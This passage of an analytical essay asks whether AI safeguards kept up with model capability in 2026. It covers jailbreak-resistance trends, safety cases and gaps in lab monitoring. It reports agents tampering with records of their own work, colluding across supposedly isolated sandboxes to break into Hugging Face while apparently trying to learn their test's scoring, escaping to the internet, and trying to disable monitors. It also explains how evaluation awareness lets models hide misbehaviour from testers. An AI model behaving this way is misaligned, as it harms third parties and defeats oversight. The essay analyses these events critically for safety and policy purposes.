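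The developers' reports agree with AISI's. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions. OpenAI said that some of its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own work, although their reasoning remained transparent when they did so. METR found no evidence that any of them had altered their recorded reasoning. Mowshowitz notes that monitors could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts by the newer GPT-6.2 Astra when they had access to both its reasoning and its actions, but he expects that to change.

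### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness weakens another main source of evidence, the tests that developers run before release. A hygiene inspector arrives unannounced so that the restaurant can't clean up first. AI testers similarly try to hide that a test is under way, but models have become good at detecting the small inconsistencies that reveal a simulated office or network.

Rates of evaluation awareness are now high. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. These results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

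If a model can tell when it is being tested, the results can greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of tests, it will misbehave in 3% of all tests, which is not far from the true rate. If it recognises 96%, it will misbehave in only 0.2%, and the testers will think it 25 times safer than it is. They would need 500 runs on average to see a single case.

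This assumes the worst about the model. The extreme case is Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well only until it no longer has to. But a model can wonder whether something is a test without deciding that it is, and a model that does decide so may behave exactly as it otherwise would. It might even act with less restraint if it thinks nothing is real, in which case the tests would make it look more dangerous than it is. Still, OpenAI has found that being watched does affect some models. Its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was present.

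Testers can make their simulations more realistic, and they can look inside a model for signs of suspicion that don't appear in its written output. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about how much testers can learn from *honeypots*, staged opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and everyday internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Real work is the most realistic test, but the network agent could delete real backups if it misbehaved during that work.

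## Have safeguards kept up with capability so far?

Companies deployed far more capable models in 2025 and 2026, so there is now evidence to test the claim that developers will build safeguards that match their systems. Safeguards have done best at stopping people from misusing models and worst at containing the companies' own agents.

### Filters that take longer to beat

The AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 leading systems by December 2025, when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out. Its staff look for a *universal jailbreak*, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules, and record how long they take to find one. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest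 picture yet*.

A 40-fold increase turns ten minutes into six hours and forty minutes. Somebody acting on impulse will probably give up before then, but a criminal gang can pay someone to spend a day on it. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection varied between companies, so the gang can pick the weakest. The measurements are good evidence that companies know how to improve safeguards and have a motive to do so, since they paid for the improvement, but they are much less reassuring about how much the safeguards cover.

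Developers can also withhold a dangerous function from most users. OpenAI had limits on Astra's most advanced cyber abilities ready on the day of release, so this safeguard kept up with capability in its timing.

The models' behaviour was also reassuring at that point. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and had seen no harmful spontaneous behaviour. The House of Lords Library noted that experts agreed AI could not yet undermine human control but disagreed about when, if ever, it would.

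### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment, with no way to coordinate with the others or reach anyone's real computers. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its usual safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test.

It makes sense to test a model without refusals, because testers learn little about how much damage it could do by watching it refuse. But protecting everyone else then depends almost entirely on the closed environment.

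METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had for months been exchanging messages and files, more than 70,000 in total, on a board that nobody had authorised. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

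If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would have joined, rather than 700. These agents could read one another's messages, so when one found something that worked, others could copy it. A developer that runs a thousand agents in contact with each other can't assume that each will behave independently.

OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Security staff at Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.

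Hugging Face also had trouble with other companies' safeguards. According to an earlier Fortune report that Gioino links to, the company turned to a Chinese open-source model to fend off the attack because the guardrails on American models got in the way. A filter that blocks hacking can easily block people trying to understand how they were hacked.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, with some break-ins as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said the models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on its public versions. Two companies had now made much the same mistake, and Anthropic's disclosure came at least three months after its earliest incident.

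### Safeguards left off

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, believe the problem goes beyond these cases. At a briefing in Washington on 29 September, Chan said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He said this may have been a factor in some of the recent incidents but didn't name one.

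Chan is probably well informed. The day before, he had published a paper on AI that speeds up its own development, and his co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Both companies had also already admitted the gap in the July cases. But those admissions concern tests, and Chan's complaint is broader. Both companies monitor a good deal of everyday work by their own models, and his remarks don't establish how often that monitoring is missing.

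Chan also said that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable". People can hardly do without such tools, because reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person about 580 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks.

A company can add a safeguard it has neglected much faster than one nobody knows how to build. The neglected safeguards include keeping tests away from real networks and some of the protection against theft. In April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* already advised developers to protect their most important software from theft, including theft by AI systems. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on the RAND Corporation's five-level security scale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.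 The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. If the report is right, a hostile government might be able to steal a model and remove its safeguards. The claim that developers will build safeguards to match their systems would then have to cover that government too.

Developers could not have taken the precautions in the other group, however diligent they were. AISI's directors wrote in November that no known method fully ensures that models always act as their developers intend, according to Head Topics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*.

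| Precaution | Do people know how? | Record in 2026 | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep test agents away from real networks | Yes | Failed at OpenAI and Anthropic | Motive |
| Monitor internal tests as closely as public models | Yes, though monitors miss things | Off in Anthropic's tests, and missed the attack at OpenAI | Motive, verification |
| Protect models from the best-funded thieves | Partly | Reportedly about level 3 of 5 | Motive, coverage |
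| Ensure that a model always acts as intended | No | No known method | Know-how |
| Find out how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching | Not reliably | Models often suspect a test | Verification |

The entries for motive are judgements. A company may have been careless, or may not have realised how capable its agents had become. But both companies had the skill and money to apply these precautions, and a lack of scientific knowledge does not explain why they didn't.

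### A letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors wrote to the British prime minister on 29 November, and the government published their letter the next day. The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is mainly about companies that use AI to build their next AI. Burnham read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee: the directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

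De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This does not show that the techniques will fail, but the companies that want to build such systems should be able to supply evidence that the techniques will work.

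A figure in the letter shows how human checking could fall behind even if nobody becomes less careful. According to Inc. Russia, an average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day checking that work could have given each hour of it about two hours in January, but could give it only about ten minutes now.

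The directors expect companies to hand more of the checking to other AI systems, whose mistakes could affect the next generation of models. AI systems are not yet very good at judging safety research. In August, Anthropic introduced a test of how well models assess safety research proposals, and the model it tested agreed with experienced human researchers in 60% of cases, Business Standard reports.

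The problem may also be hard to anticipate. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so governments learn late what those models can do. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that, according to the letter, signs of AI improving itself without people might appear only after the process has begun.

The directors also give reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow AI research, and models still struggle to interpret ambiguous results. Many of the figures are the companies' own estimates. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, stresses that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The letter is a serious warning about timing, but it doesn't report that control has already been lost.

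### Solved on the first attempt

A day after the letter came out, AISI published a test result that made the worry about timing more concrete. Its hardest cyberattack test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, and GPT-6 Astra solved it too.

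According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the models carried out original security research during the test, which AISI had not seen before. The simulated company had no staff defending it, and the models had none of their usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show whether the public version's safeguards or alert defenders would have stopped such an attack. AISI nevertheless regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

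The longer trend depends less on any one test. AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.3-fold if it doubles every five. If hazard grew in proportion to task length, which is only a rough assumption, safeguards that improved just fast enough to offset the old trend would let harm almost double in a year of the new one.

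Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the increase may reflect officials getting better at recognising AI's involvement. One attack that month forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. If the attackers got past the filters on a closed model, a 40-fold improvement was not enough, but if they used open models, the better filters made no difference because they cover only closed ones.

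### Who does the checking?

Independent testers were already struggling before Zero Energy. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that the pace of development and soaring computing costs were straining their work, while models were becoming harder to measure. The US government's testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

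They also depend on the companies' goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Anthropic did not end its cooperation altogether, since AISI's December results include a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, but a company that can decide each time whether to submit a model has a lot of power over AISI.

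More access would not be enough if the tests were too narrow. In a paper of 13 November, Anthropic criticised safety tests that ask a model a single question and count how often it refuses. A model that gives a harmful answer 2% of the time passes 98% of these tests, but in a conversation of 20 questions the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. This assumes that the answers are independent, and a user who gradually changes the context may get harmful answers more often. Anthropic therefore recommends failing a model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in a simulated conversation. For cybersecurity tests, it also recommends precautions that would have been useful in July, namely restricted environments and real-time monitoring.

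### Making the argument beforehand

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence and made in advance, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator has to make a case that the regulator accepts. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, whereas the night before the *Challenger* launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to delay.

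The claim for the network agent might be that it will never destroy the last copy of a customer's data. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes several ways to support such a claim. A developer can argue that the system is too weak to do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not use its abilities to do harm. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as failed attempts in testing, a proof that the agent can't reach the backup server, or a long record of good conduct.

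All three arguments have become harder to make for the most capable models. OpenAI can no longer argue that its strongest model is too weak for the most serious cyberattacks, its containment and monitoring failed together in July, and models can often tell when they are being tested. *Safety cases for frontier AI* said in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Two years later, De Zoete and Burnikell found no reliable evidence that anyone had solved this.

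A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review later found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway.

OpenAI now wants companies to provide something close to a safety case as models advance. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before its model passed each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first limit, this would mainly mean showing that people could still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of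 human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing.

Like a law that binds every company, the proposal addresses motive and coverage at once. But OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Measuring capability is also a problem. OpenAI would rely largely on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

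where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a 1 in 2 chance has a perplexity of 2, so a lower number is better.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that these numbers are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a limit while making its model more capable in other ways. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them.

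### Is the feedback working?

An optimist can see 2026 as ordinary engineering. Agents did some damage, people found out, and the companies stopped, published what had happened and made repairs before a catastrophe. In October OpenAI described testing its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors. Those tests included July's failure, much as other aircraft makers learned from the Comet crashes.

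Disclosure also improved. A victim had to announce the July attack, but when another OpenAI model gained internet access on 20 September, the company announced it within five days. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next advanced models by six weeks to strengthen safety. It said no incident had prompted the decision, which, if true, makes the delay a precaution.

Pessimists can point out that the September escape came only two months after the July one, despite OpenAI's tighter controls. A more serious objection is that developers may stop seeing the failures they need to learn from. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher who had joined OpenAI almost five years earlier, argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave without human constraints. He welcomes outside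 oversight and international coordination, but doesn't think a slower pace will be enough.

That overstates the situation in 2026. Although the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test and trying to work out how it scored them, investigators could still reconstruct their misbehavior. But his worry applies better to more careful models. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes how models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor, a combination that would make them hard to judge.

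With invented numbers, it is easy to see how both readings can fit the same record:

| | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents in a year | 100 | 50 |
| Share that monitors catch | 90% | 70% |
| Incidents the company knows about | 90 | 35 |
| Incidents nobody notices | 10 | 15 |

The later models behave better, but the company's records overstate the improvement. Known incidents have fallen by more than 60%, while the number of incidents that nobody notices, and so nobody repairs, has risen by half.

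Outsiders can help tell the two readings apart because they don't rely on the developer's monitor. If monitoring works well, customers and victims should seldom be the first to discover an incident, as Hugging Face was in July. Such cases can be counted only if somebody reports them. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the British government what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the July attack and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).
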